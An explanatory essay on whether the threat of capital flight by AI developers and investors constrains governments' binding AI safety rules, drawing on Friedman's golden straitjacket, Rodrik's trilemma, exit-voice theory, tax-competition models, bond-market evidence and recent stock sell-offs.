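# The golden straitjacket and AI regulation: does fear of capital flight limit what governments can require of AI developers?

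## What is the golden straitjacket, and what would it mean for AI rules?

The golden straitjacket is a name for the market-friendly policies that a country must adopt to attract money from global investors, and for the narrowing of political choice that follows. Thomas Friedman, a foreign affairs columnist at The New York Times, coined the phrase in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), a popular book about globalisation after the Cold War. He had currencies, budgets and trade in mind, but people now make much the same argument about artificial intelligence. They say that if a government imposes strict safety duties, AI companies and their money will go elsewhere.

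Hardly anyone has studied AI regulation as a case of Friedman's golden straitjacket. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, is probably the closest work. It examines how governments and companies use AI rules strategically to protect their own interests, which it describes as an overlooked side of the subject. The link between the straitjacket and AI therefore rests mostly on analogy, and how well the analogy holds depends on what Friedman originally claimed.

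### The list and the herd

Friedman lists sixteen "golden rules" that a country must adopt or "be seen as moving toward". They include low inflation, a convertible currency and a balanced or nearly balanced budget. The country must lower tariffs, remove quotas and export more. It must also shrink its bureaucracy, privatise industries and utilities, and reduce corruption and subsidies. Foreigners must be free to buy companies, shares and bonds, and banking, telecommunications and pensions must be open to private competition. The rules also call for deregulation, both of capital markets and across the economy.

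Investors, whom he calls the electronic herd, enforce the straitjacket. The "short-horn cattle" trade shares, bonds and currencies, and range from pension funds to individuals trading online at home. The "long-horn cattle" are multinationals such as Intel and General Electric, which build factories and so commit for longer, though he thought even they had begun to move surprisingly fast. According to US Treasury figures in the book, nearly $1.3 trillion of private capital went to emerging markets in the 1990s, compared with about $170 billion in the 1980s.

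His best example of the herd's influence comes from Canada. Early in 1995, while parliament was debating the budget, a team from the credit-rating agency Moody's came to Ottawa and warned that Canada would lose its top rating unless it cut its deficit. A downgrade would have raised borrowing costs for the government and for every Canadian company that borrowed abroad, so in this story the warning put pressure on the government before any downgrade. The finance ministry conceded "a tangible loss of economic sovereignty".

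Friedman predicted that when a country puts on the jacket, "your economy grows and your politics shrinks." He expected growth to come from trade, foreign investment and more efficient use of resources. Politics would shrink because, whichever party was in office, straying too far from the jacket's rules would drive investors away, raise interest rates and lower share prices. Voters would be left to choose between parties with similar economic policies, a choice he compared to Pepsi or Coke. He thought American voters had roughly that choice on economics between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole in 1996, as did British voters between Tony Blair and John Major in 1997.

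Friedman allowed for exceptions to the golden straitjacket. Germany, Japan and France followed most of its rules but not all, Malaysia and Russia adopted them and then dropped them, and oil states thought they could do without them. These exceptions are reasonable as description, but they make his claim hard to test, because any country that breaks a rule without harm can be counted as a partial adopter.

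None of the sixteen rules on the list concerns product safety. A law requiring every AI developer, foreign or domestic, to test its models before release would not, on its face, break any of them. The closest rule calls for general deregulation, but its stated purpose is to increase domestic competition. Applying the straitjacket to AI therefore requires the further assumption that investors and companies react to the cost of a safety rule the way bond traders react to a deficit.

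The rest of the book only partly supports that premise. Friedman quotes a manager at a French electronics firm who compared the 35-hour week to making sprinters race in flippers, so protective rules do appear in the book as a handicap. But he also says that investors in Bangkok grew so much richer than the government that they could evade every environmental regulation through corruption. This differs from capital flight because the rules became ineffective while still on the books, without anyone having to leave or threaten to leave.

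Investors also demand some rules. In 1997, they fled South Korea after learning that it held $10 billion of foreign currency, not the $30 billion it had claimed. The finance ministry then began emailing them its reserve figures at the end of every business day. The book devotes a chapter to investors' demand for disclosure and common accounting standards. Their reaction to AI regulation may likewise depend on the kind of rule. Requiring AI companies to publish their test results might bother investors much less than a power to block a model's release, though this is a guess based on 1990s finance.

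### How reviewers took it

In 1999, Salon's review called the book important, and Adam Yarmolinsky, a professor of public policy, praised its "rational, informed enthusiasm". On the left, Tikkun (1999) read the straitjacket as shorthand for a neoliberal agenda of small government and low wages. Prospect's *The global cliché* complained that the accepted view of the future kept changing: in 1979 everyone knew it was a struggle over resources, in 1989 everyone knew it was a struggle over manufacturing, and now everyone knew it belonged to countries that tore down their walls.

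The economist Benjamin Friedman (no relation), writing in The New York Review of Books, thought Thomas Friedman's description of globalisation was largely true but his view of investors much too kind. He noted that South Korea had neither a budget deficit nor a significant trade deficit before its crisis. Korea and Malaysia, whose finances were relatively transparent, fared no better than Thailand and Indonesia, where information was hard to get. If he was right, following the straitjacket's list of rules did not protect a country, and a finance minister could not use the list to predict what would set off the next capital flight.

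The reviewer's other objection bears more directly on AI. Thomas Friedman wanted countries to wear the straitjacket and also keep social safety nets and protect the environment. The reviewer doubted that investors like safety nets or the taxes that pay for them, and he saw no basis for Friedman's optimism about the environment. The same problem would arise for AI safety rules. Either the straitjacket leaves governments more choice than the Pepsi-or-Coke passage suggests, or governments cannot have the protections Friedman thought they should have.

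John Lloyd disputed the second prediction in *Like a Dallas Cowboys Cheerleader*, a review for the London Review of Books. He argued that politics moves from the old industrial ministries to international bodies, pressure groups and conflicts over the family, rather than shrinking. Even on economics, Labour and the Conservatives were far apart on the euro. His criticism seems fair, and politics might move next to a new subject such as AI safety. Later, *Zippie World!* in The Nation disputed the claim that no one controlled the herd, arguing that the International Monetary Fund did, on orders from the US Treasury. To the extent that this is true, some of the discipline of the 1990s came from a lender that could set conditions, and there is no such lender in AI policy.

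### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik (2000), in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, gave the straitjacket a place in a more careful theory. He started from a standard result about money. A country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy all at once; it has to give one of them up. Rodrik proposed a political version, in which the three things are:

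- deep international economic integration, meaning that borders no longer get in the way of trade and investment
- the nation-state, with independent power to make and administer law
- mass politics, meaning that everyone can vote, people are politically mobilised, and institutions respond to them.

A society can have any two of the three in full. Differences between countries' laws make it more expensive to trade and invest across borders, so complete integration requires that those differences no longer hinder commerce. One way is to move law-making to the world level, which keeps mass politics but gives up the nation-state; Rodrik called this global federalism. Another is for national governments to write every rule so that it hinders commerce as little as possible. This is the golden straitjacket, and it gives up mass politics because voters who want something else cannot be allowed to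 get it. The third option is to keep both the nation-state and mass politics and accept less integration, as countries did after 1945 under the Bretton Woods system, when they cut tariffs but kept controls on capital.

Rodrik's version applies to AI rules more easily than Friedman's list does, because it covers domestic regulation in general, including safety duties on AI developers. Such regulation would have to follow international standards or avoid hindering global markets. Rodrik borrowed the example of an exploding soda bottle to point out that a country's product liability law protects its shoppers, and that international law is at best a partial substitute. On that view, safety law helps make a market work, though it also imposes costs on firms.

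The trilemma describes extremes, though. Rodrik thought the world of 2000 was far from fully integrated, because people still kept most of their investments at home and even the border between the United States and Canada depressed trade. He called it "debatable" whether Friedman had described the present, but granted that Friedman was "on to something". The jacket is not necessarily permanent, either. The gold standard was an early version of it, and governments found they could no longer follow its rules once workers had the vote and unions. Argentina tied its peso to the dollar in 1991, and by 2001 it was cutting pensions to keep paying its foreign creditors. Strikes and riots then brought down the government.

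*The Political-Economy Trilemma*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, tries to test the theory using data on 139 countries from 1975 to 2016. It scores each country on globalisation, sovereignty and democracy and checks whether more of one goes with less of the others. All three trade off in developing countries, but only globalisation and sovereignty do in industrialised ones. If that holds, rich countries have given up some independence to integrate without a matching loss of democracy, which counts against the view that the straitjacket would silence voters in the United States or the European Union. However, national averages cannot establish what happens in a single industry, especially one with as few companies as AI.

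### From budgets to AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. Training means running enormous amounts of data through a model on many thousands of specialised chips, which takes data centres, electricity, scarce researchers and a great deal of money. In an essay on AI regulation, Koonin counts the concentration of this work in a few private companies among the real problems that AI poses. This concentration also makes AI developers different from Friedman's herd, which was so anonymous that he liked to say there was nobody to call. A minister who is worried about losing an AI developer can call the company directly, and the company can call the minister.

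A binding safety rule is a legal duty, backed by penalties, to test a model, report on it, secure it against theft or withhold it because of the harm it could do. For example, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, which can seek fines from those that don't. By contrast, Lawfare describes the promises that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 as voluntary. Companies have little reason to leave over promises they can quietly drop, so the straitjacket argument applies mainly to binding rules.

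"Capital flight" covers several different events. Portfolio capital, meaning shares and bonds, can leave a country in seconds. But when a fund sells its shares in an AI company, somebody else buys them, and the offices and chips stay where they are. Such sales do damage by lowering the company's share price and making its next expansion more expensive to finance.

Direct investment is ownership of the working assets themselves, such as data centres. Few companies would tear down a data centre over a reporting duty, so a country is more likely to lose the next one to another country. That loss is hard to see or to attribute to a particular law. Skilled staff can also leave if another country will admit them, though Rodrik observed that the movement of labour was usually severely restricted. Nor do staff choose where to live only by how light the regulation is. In Friedman's book, a computer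 manufacturer in Brazil tells the state governor that tax breaks alone will not bring engineers there, because they also want a forest worth living near.

A company can also move its legal seat, the place where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, without moving most of its engineers. The jurisdiction it leaves may then lose mainly tax revenue and authority over the firm.

Withdrawing a product is not capital flight, though *The Batch*-style lists of losses from regulation often include it.

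*Innovation Can't Win*, a piece in the teaching company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, discusses the burden of AI laws. Its examples from Europe are that Meta restricted the image features of its Llama 3 model there and Apple delayed some AI features. European users went without those features, but neither example involves a company closing an office or investors selling their stake.

The distinction matters because many rules apply to anyone who sells in a place, regardless of where the seller is based. A developer that moves its headquarters abroad but keeps its European customers still has to obey such rules. Public argument tends to blur the distinction. For example, an opinion piece in The European Conservative attacking the European Union's AI Act went straight from the French developer Mistral's warning that the Act "could kill our company" to a report that foreign countries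 were trying to lure away its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. Mistral's warning was about a company failing, while the report was about a company moving, and evidence of one risk is not evidence of the other.

### Two questions

Whether capital flight limits AI rules depends on two questions. The first is whether capital would leave, and if so, which kind, how much and in response to which rules. Researchers can study what investors and companies did after governments acted, including how bond markets have responded to regulation. The second is whether governments behave as though capital would leave. Researchers can look for evidence in bills that ministers delayed, weakened or never introduced, and in the reasons they gave.

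A government's fear of capital flight may not match what companies would actually do. It may drop a rule that no company would have moved to avoid. Failing to adopt or enforce a rule because companies or investors are expected to react badly is usually called regulatory chill. It is hard to detect from the outside because a rule that never passes leaves no reaction to measure. A government can also make the opposite mistake if it passes a rule, confident that companies will stay, and the next data centre is built elsewhere.

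Belief was part of the theory from the start. In Friedman's account, a country has to be *seen* to follow the rules. Rodrik wrote of policies that governments "believe will earn them market confidence". Manmohan Singh, who opened India's economy as finance minister in 1991, told Friedman that the perceptions of other participants matter much more in a globalised economy, "whether they are right or wrong", and that a government has to take them into account in its decisions.

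## How could the threat of leaving restrain a government?

When a government proposes a binding safety rule, a company that would have to obey it can compare staying with moving. The government cannot see that comparison, so it estimates whether the company would leave, then keeps, softens or drops the rule. The company may try to influence the estimate with an exit threat, a statement or hint that it will leave or invest elsewhere if the rule passes. But officials can also make their own guess and soften the rule before any company has spoken. Most of the theory behind this account concerns taxes, factories and pollution, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

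### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can react to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice.

Some eighteenth-century writers welcomed capital's ability to leave a country. Merchants had begun to hold wealth in bills of exchange, written orders to pay that could cross borders without leaving a trace. Montesquieu thought this forced rulers to govern more wisely, because sudden seizures of wealth now gained them little. Adam Smith wrote that land cannot move, but the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and would leave a country where tax inspectors pried too much.

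Hirschman thought that by the 1970s the same freedom to move capital had become a menace. Capital often fled countries that planned to tax the privileges of the rich or to share out the gains from growth. Even where the threat of flight failed to stop a reform, it made the reform more expensive. Whether capital flight does good or harm therefore depends on the policy it blocks.

He also thought the threat was much weaker in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go. They use voice instead, trying to influence public opinion and policy. If that holds for AI, a developer's threat to leave should carry less weight in the United States than in a small country, and US developers should lobby more and threaten to leave less often.

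*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) turns these ideas into a game between a government and a citizen, who could just as well be a company. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example through a new tax. The citizen can exit, object, or carry on as before. Two numbers settle most of what follows:

- E is what the citizen gets by leaving, where putting up with the loss counts as 0. The threat to leave is credible only if E is above 0.
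- L is what the government gets from keeping the citizen. The government depends on the citizen only if L is above 1, so that it would rather keep the citizen than keep what it took.

The government gives in to a company's objection only if it believes the company could leave and would mind losing it. Even a company that the government badly needs gets nothing if everyone knows it cannot leave.

A longer version of the game starts one step earlier, when the government decides whether to take the benefit at all. If the government depends on a citizen who could credibly leave, it does not take the benefit. Nobody then objects or leaves, so a researcher who counted threats and departures would miss the most powerful companies. As a possible real case, the paper suggests that Washington rescued the banks faster than the car makers in 2008 partly because finance could more credibly leave. But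 bank failures also spread faster than car makers' failures, and that alone might explain the government's speed.

Hirschman expected those who cannot leave to rely on voice, but in the model they keep quiet because their objections achieve nothing. Hirschman's view seems closer to how lobbying works. In the model, an objection can harm the government, but the harm is the same whether or not the government yields, so it never changes the decision. Real companies can also offer campaign money or expert knowledge that officials lack, even if they cannot move.

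### Lindblom's prison

The political scientist Charles Lindblom went further in "The Market as Prison" (1982), arguing that nobody has to threaten or lobby. As Farrelly (2007) summarises the argument in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, a government cannot order businesses to invest, hire people or lower their prices, so it has to induce them. A reform that makes investment less attractive is therefore punished automatically by unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly's examples are doubling the minimum wage overnight and imposing the strictest possible environmental rules. Some voters would like both, but parties do not propose them because they can foresee the result.

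Lindblom concluded that democratic nation states have only ever arisen alongside market systems, yet no market society can become fully democratic, because the market imprisons policy. The market represses change but does not stop it completely. On Farrelly's reading, a society can still push a reform through when the likely benefits exceed the likely punishment.

An AI developer might therefore respond to a safety law by quietly planning a smaller expansion, and a minister who expected this might never propose the law. But the argument fits broad reforms better than narrow ones. A higher minimum wage changes the plans of thousands of employers, while a testing requirement for a handful of AI developers would affect employment much less, unless other businesses took it as a sign that they would be regulated next.

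Businesses can also use their control over investment deliberately to influence governments. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of the Obama years, argues that scholars have paid too much attention to lobbying and campaign finance and too little to this control. Even when investment falls mainly because of market forces, as in the crash of 2008, companies can offer to resume it in exchange for concessions. Once they have shown that this works, the threat of withholding investment may be enough to win concessions.

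But companies also depend on governments. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of Lindblom's earlier work on politics and markets, one of his general rules is that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. A company that leaves one government has to find another to protect its property and enforce its contracts.

### Why competing governments might all go too low

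So far this section has considered one government and one company. When there are several governments, each one's fear of losing capital can leave all of them worse off. The standard model of this is in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986).

They imagine a country of many small, identical towns, each with a fixed amount of land. The country's total stock of capital is also fixed, but capital moves freely between towns until it earns the same after-tax return everywhere. Each town pays for public services with a tax on capital and a head tax, which charges every resident the same amount. Something outside the town's control limits the head tax.

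Let K be the capital in a town, t the tax on each unit of it, and φ the number of units the town expects to lose when it raises t by one. A small tax rise brings in revenue in proportion to K but loses revenue in proportion to t × φ. The town keeps raising the tax until

value to residents of the last dollar of services = 1 / (1 − tφ/K).

The fraction tφ/K is the share of the extra revenue that the town expects to lose when capital leaves. If that share is one fifth, the last dollar of services has to be worth $1.25 to residents. The town therefore rejects a project worth $1.10 per dollar spent, although residents would be better off with it.

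The towns are identical, so they all behave the same way. If they all raised the tax together, no capital would move, because the total amount of capital is fixed and every town would have the same tax. Owners of capital would earn less. Each town avoids raising the tax because capital would leave, but none would leave if the others raised it too.

Wilson's survey *Theories of Tax Competition* explains why governments competing for capital set their taxes too low. When one region raises its tax, capital moves to other regions and adds to their tax revenue. The first region's government ignores this gain because it serves only its own residents, so it has too little reason to raise taxes.

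The tax model works through revenue, and a safety rule raises none, so concluding that AI rules will be too weak everywhere would require a model that includes safety rules.

### When competition gives the right rules

Oates and Schwab built such a model in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) and reached a more optimistic result. Local officials choose a tax or subsidy on mobile capital and a standard for local environmental quality, and they want more capital because it raises wages. If the workers in each jurisdiction are alike and decide by majority vote, officials set the tax on capital at zero and tighten the environmental standard until a slightly cleaner environment would cost society as much as residents would pay for it. In that case there is no race to the bottom, in which governments keep weakening their rules to win the same companies, because voters weigh the higher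 wages against the pollution they would have to live with.

The zero tax matters because a tax on capital, as Wilson's survey describes it, is a gap between what another unit of capital is worth to a region and what it really costs. Without that gap, the region loses nothing on balance when the last unit leaves. With a positive tax, each unit that leaves takes revenue with it, so officials have a reason to relax the pollution standard to keep capital in the region. Oates and Schwab found that a positive tax distorts environmental choices as well as budgets.

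The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. When Zodrow and Mieszkowski let towns use the head tax freely, the towns also stop taxing capital and provide the right amount of services. Two assumptions do most of the work of separating them:

- Zodrow and Mieszkowski limit the head tax, so towns have to tax mobile capital if they want more services. In the efficient case of Oates and Schwab, governments leave capital untaxed.
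- Oates and Schwab need a jurisdiction full of similar workers. Where residents differ, for instance because some live on wages and others do not, the majority can choose a standard that is wrong for the whole population.

AI rules probably meet neither condition for efficiency. Governments tax the profits of AI companies and the salaries of their staff, so they lose revenue when a developer leaves. Voters' interests also differ, since only some own shares in a developer or work for one.

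Neither model deals with harm that crosses borders. Zodrow and Mieszkowski rule out such spillovers, and Oates and Schwab study local environmental quality. An AI model trained in one country can do damage in another, so the voters who bear the cost of a safety rule may get only part of the benefit. Both the lost revenue and the spillover would push governments towards rules that are too weak.

Assuming that capital moves freely exaggerates the pressure on governments, because data centres and engineering teams don't. Wilson's survey of environmental races concluded that they depend critically on which taxes and subsidies an economic model makes available to governments. It also reports that the economist Hans-Werner Sinn showed that independent governments set product quality standards too low when regions trade the products. That may be a closer comparison than factory pollution for AI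 models sold across borders.

In these models, large regions set higher taxes than small ones because a large region's tax lowers the return on capital everywhere, so owners gain less by moving away. This agrees with Hirschman's view of large countries, which he deduced from how hard it is for capital to leave them. Small regions undercut the large ones, and a region that is small enough can end up better off than it would be without tax competition. This suggests that small countries have the most to gain by offering AI developers laxer rules.

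### When would a company leave?

A hypothetical case with invented figures makes the company's side more concrete. Let c be the yearly cost the company would avoid by moving, and A the yearly value of its present location, such as good engineers and reliable electricity. M is the one-off cost of moving, and T is the number of years the company considers. It leaves if

T × c > T × A + M.

Suppose T is 5 years, A is $400 million a year and M is $2 billion. Staying is worth $2 billion over the five years, and moving would cost $2 billion. The company leaves only if it would avoid more than $4 billion in costs over that period, or $800 million a year.

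Dividing both sides by T gives c > A + M/T. A company that looks ten years ahead would leave if the rule cost it more than $600 million a year, while for one that looks only two years ahead the threshold is $1.4 billion. However far ahead it looks, a company would not leave over a rule that costs it less than A a year. The formula leaves out interest. It also leaves out the chance that the new host will later adopt the same rule, which would make moving less attractive.

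The cost of moving, M, is close to zero for an unbuilt data centre, so a government can lose a planned data centre more easily than an existing one. The company only has to compare the cost of the rule with the value of the location for that project.

The most important term is c, because it counts only the costs that the company would avoid by moving. A sales-based rule binds anyone who sells in the country, so moving avoids none of its costs, c is zero, and the condition can never hold. A location-based rule applies only to activity inside the country, such as training a model there, so a company can escape it by going elsewhere. Many laws could contain both kinds of duty. If a law cost the company in the example $1 billion a year, and $700 million of that came from sales-based duties, c would be only $300 million and the company would stay.

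Tax economists make a similar distinction. Wilson's survey contrasts taxes collected where firms produce a good, which shoppers can avoid by buying across a border, with taxes collected where people consume it, which they cannot avoid that way.

A company facing a sales-based rule can still withdraw its product. Unlike a decision to relocate, this involves comparing the cost of complying with the profit it makes from customers in that country. The company could also threaten to relocate, out of anger or to frighten other governments, but carrying out the threat would cost it money.

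### When would a government give way?

Suppose the rule would bring the country benefits worth $1 billion, and losing the company would cost it $10 billion. If p is the chance that the company leaves, the expected loss is p × $10 billion. If the country gets the benefits even when the company leaves, the government does better to drop the rule once p is above 10%. If the benefits disappear with the company, the threshold falls to about 9%.

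The threshold is low because the loss is ten times the benefit, and it changes with the estimates of both. The benefit of a safety rule is often an accident that does not happen, which is hard to value. A cautious finance ministry that cut its estimate of the benefit to $500 million would give in at a 5% chance that developers would leave.

Part of the $10 billion loss would also be another country's gain, which governments in the tax models don't count. If the company moved next door and the neighbour gained $9 billion, the two countries together would lose only $1 billion. Together, they would do better to keep the rule unless the company was certain to leave. But the first government counts only its own loss, so it drops the rule once the chance of the company leaving reaches 10%.

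A company can gain by bluffing because only it knows its A and M. Suppose moving would save the company $300 million a year in costs from the rule, and the government thinks the company could be one of two types. A rooted company has the A and M given above and would leave only to avoid costs of more than $800 million a year, so it would stay. A footloose company has an A of $100 million and an M of $500 million, which give a threshold of $200 million a year, so it would leave. The government believes there is a 20% chance that the company is footloose.

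The footloose company says it will leave, and means it. The rooted company can say the same thing just as easily, and saves $300 million a year if the government believes it. Since both types would make the threat, it doesn't help the government tell them apart, and the government's estimate of the chance that the company will leave stays at 20%. The expected loss from keeping the rule is $2 billion and the benefit is $1 billion, so the government drops it. That decision is sensible given what the government knows, but in four cases out of five it gives up $1 billion to keep a company that would have stayed anyway.

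*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* contains the same result in general form. When the government cannot tell those who can leave from those who cannot, both object, and it yields to both if it thinks a credible threat is likely enough. The paper adds that those who cannot leave should be careful not to reveal it. An AI developer that has just signed a long lease on a data centre, for example, has given the government a good deal of information about M.

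Bluffing does not always work. In the example, a government that put the chance of a footloose company at 5% would keep the rule, and hearing the threat should not change its mind. A company that repeatedly threatens to leave and then stays will also lose credibility, which matters because the same few developers deal with the same governments many times. Those repeated dealings could tempt a company to carry out one threat at a loss so that governments believe the next.

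### Strategy over AI rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their single-country game, the government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, a company can withdraw from the market, as Google did in China when it would not comply with censorship. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

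The relocation formula leaves out evasion, which may be the cheaper choice. A company that expects weak enforcement can evade the rules without paying M or giving up A. Governments can also compete by enforcing their rules weakly. Wilson's survey describes a model in which two countries choose both their tax rates and how often they audit taxpayers. If they agree on rates, the competition partly shifts to laxer audits. The AI equivalent would be a strict law with few inspectors.

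Lancieri and colleagues also stress capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. They say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and Mistral partly managed something similar with the European Union. Capture and fear of exit can look the same from the outside because both lead to weaker rules. But they would need different remedies, because better information about A and M would not help a regulator that was already on the company's side.

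According to *AI regulation*, governments and companies have to trade off two risks across countries. If countries' rules differ, companies can exploit the gaps (regulatory arbitrage). If each country insists on enforcing its own rules, companies may have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Because companies bear that cost too, some may support common rules.

The framework sets out possible outcomes without estimating their costs or probabilities, so it cannot show how often an exit threat would work. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 rescinded several Biden-era safety measures, and Lancieri and colleagues, who proposed the framework, read it as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in the areas that matter most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training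 data, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They worry most that countries might instead converge on the permissive rules that companies want.

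## Do investors punish governments for the rules they make?

A government that fears capital flight has to guess what investors react to. Friedman's list implied that they watch nearly everything a government does. In 1997 the political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed investors in government debt in London and Frankfurt and found that they watched rather little of it. If that is still true, bondholders would hardly notice a safety rule for AI developers. Shareholders might notice one, because AI companies now make up so much of the stock market.

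### What bond investors watch

In the 1990s many scholars took the convergence view, expecting open capital markets to push governments of every party towards low taxes, small welfare states and light regulation. Paulette Kurzer's *Business and Banking* suggested that pressure from finance made it very hard for social democrats to carry out their policies. Philip Cerny wrote in 1995 that globalisation had undercut the state's capacity to make policy "in all but a few areas". Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* that markets had taken over much of governments' authority. Geoffrey Garrett and others, who took the divergence view, pointed out that countries equally open to trade and finance still had very different welfare states.

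As Mosley (2019) later recalled, she read Kurzer in a graduate seminar and asked whether anyone had evidence that investors really thought this way. She posted letters to institutional investors, met those who agreed in the first half of 1997, and went back in autumn 1998, just after the Asian financial crisis. Her research came to include sixty-four interviews with fund managers. She also ran regressions on the interest rates that rich democracies paid on their bonds, comparing countries with one another and over time. Much simplified, the test looks like this:

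interest rate = a + b × inflation + c × deficit + d × how the government divides its spending

If investors care about inflation and deficits but not about the details of the budget, b and c should be clearly positive and d close to zero.

Mosley (2000), in *Room to Move*, concluded from both interviews and regressions that financial markets put "strong but narrowly defined" pressure on rich democracies. Fund managers cared about inflation and about the deficit as a share of national income. They cared little about how a government split its budget between, say, health and defence, or about the details of tax and labour law. On this account, a government can run a large welfare state without paying more to borrow, provided it raises enough tax to fund it.

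The explanation is what a bondholder could lose and how much effort it takes to find out. An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums. If it pays 5% a year and inflation is 2%, the holder gains about 3% in real terms. If inflation rises to 4%, the gain drops to about 1%. Bondholders therefore watch inflation, as well as the deficit, because heavy borrowing can lead to inflation and means more bonds for sale.

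Investors also face the risk of default. Their expected yearly loss is roughly the chance of default that year times the share of the money they would lose. To use invented figures, a rich country might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of default, and investors might lose half their money if it happened, which gives an expected loss of 0.005%. If a new labour law doubled the chance, an investor should ask for another 0.005 percentage points of interest, or $50 a year on each $1 million lent. That is less than the time spent reading the law would cost. In a poorer country, where the chance might be 4%, a policy that raised it to 5% would add $5,000 a year per million to the expected loss if the same share were lost, so it makes sense to read about pensions, strikes and who is likely to win the next election. This is why Mosley expected investors to examine a much wider range of policies in poorer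 countries.

Requiring developers to test AI models before release has no obvious effect on inflation, and in a rich country it would hardly change the chance of default. It could matter to bondholders indirectly, if it hurt AI companies so much that tax revenue fell and the deficit grew. But bondholders would then be reacting to the deficit, and the rule would have to be very costly to increase the deficit enough for them to notice.

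### Later evidence

Mosley, Paniagua and Wibbels (2020), in *Moving markets?*, tested the narrow view on particular laws. They examined the 47 most significant reforms to corporate tax and labour regulation in 37 countries between 2004 and 2012, and found little sign of a systematic reaction in daily bond market data. They had predicted this from a three-equation model of the economy that most economists and finance professionals accept. Such models typically link output, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. They don't clearly predict whether making it easier to dismiss workers, for example, should raise or lower a government's borrowing costs, so traders who accept the model have no agreed way to bet on the reform.

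Some observers had said that investors also watch product standards, the closest parallel in this debate to an AI safety rule. The reasoning in *Moving markets?* should apply to these standards, but none of the 47 reforms involved them.

The evidence on poorer countries has become less clear. Bond prices there sometimes move dramatically when the left wins an election, and these cases get a lot of attention. But Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019), in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?*, argued that neither elections in general nor left-wing victories are systematically associated with significant changes in what governments pay to borrow. They think a government's ideology is a rather poor guide for investors to what it will do. This is compatible with investors scrutinizing a broad range of policies, but it suggests that investors in poorer countries are less hostile to the left than they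 are reputed to be.

Mosley wrote or co-wrote all three studies, so their findings are less independent than they might seem. There is also some evidence that the rich democracies she studied differ from one another. How strongly market pressure pushes a government to cut its deficit seems to depend on how much of its debt foreigners hold.

Even narrow pressure from investors can rule out many policies. A party that wants a costly programme may be unable to borrow for it at a tolerable rate, and may drop the promise after the election or never make it. Globalisation also limits campaign promises because treaties forbid some policies and uncertainty about the world economy makes others hard to deliver. But most AI safety rules would cost the public budget little, so limits on borrowing would rarely stop a government from adopting them.

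A bigger gap for AI, which Mosley described herself, is that her research left out direct investment. She had planned to compare bond and share investors with companies that build factories abroad, and had visited a Honda plant in England. But she realised that foreign firms already in Britain were an unusual group, because they had chosen to be there. Her finding therefore covers people who lend to governments, but not a company deciding where to put its next data centre, and the details of regulation could matter a great deal to such a company.

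### Britain in September 2022

The best-known recent case of investors forcing a rich democracy to change course began with a budget. On 23 September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, funded by borrowing, on top of an expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. He published no independent forecast alongside them. Within three days the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. The interest rate on thirty-year government bonds rose from under 4% to about 5% in less than a week.

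Pension funds made the fall worse. Many had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds, and when bond prices dropped they had to hand over more collateral. They sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England began buying them on 28 September. Kwarteng dropped his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax on 3 October and lost his job on the 14th. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the other tax cuts three days later, and on 20 October the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced that she would resign.

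Investors sold after this budget, even though much of it should have pleased them according to Friedman's list. The budget scrapped a planned rise in company tax, promised lighter planning rules and removed a cap on bankers' bonuses. Investors were calmer once the government had restored the company tax rise. They seem to have objected to the borrowing and the missing forecast, as Mosley's work would predict. Pension funds were forced to sell, so the rise in interest rates overstates how harshly investors judged the plan itself.

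The market reaction in 2022 was also unusually fast. Third Way, a Washington think tank, argues that American bond markets move mostly on economic news and expectations about the central bank, and often take weeks or months to respond to fiscal policy. The 2022 episode gives finance ministers good reason to fear a large unfunded tax cut, but it is much weaker evidence that investors would punish a law on AI testing.

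### When AI companies move the whole index

Unlike bondholders, shareholders own a company's profits, which gives them additional reasons to care about regulation. AI companies are also now very large relative to the economies around them. In 2024 they accounted for around 13% of company revenue and 23% of capital spending in the United States. In Taiwan their combined market value was more than twice the island's yearly output.

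If AI companies make up 40% of a share index and a new rule cuts their value by 10%, the index falls 4% if nothing else changes. Voters see that in their pensions and savings. But a fall in share prices does not directly raise the government's interest bill, which makes this different from what happened to Britain.

The largest recent sell-off that people have linked to AI policy came on 5 November 2026. Two days earlier, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections, and voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to curb data centre construction. The Nasdaq Composite was down 5.2% by midday, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, and it closed 5.5% lower. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the losses partly to fear that the Democratic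 victory could stall the expansion of AI infrastructure.

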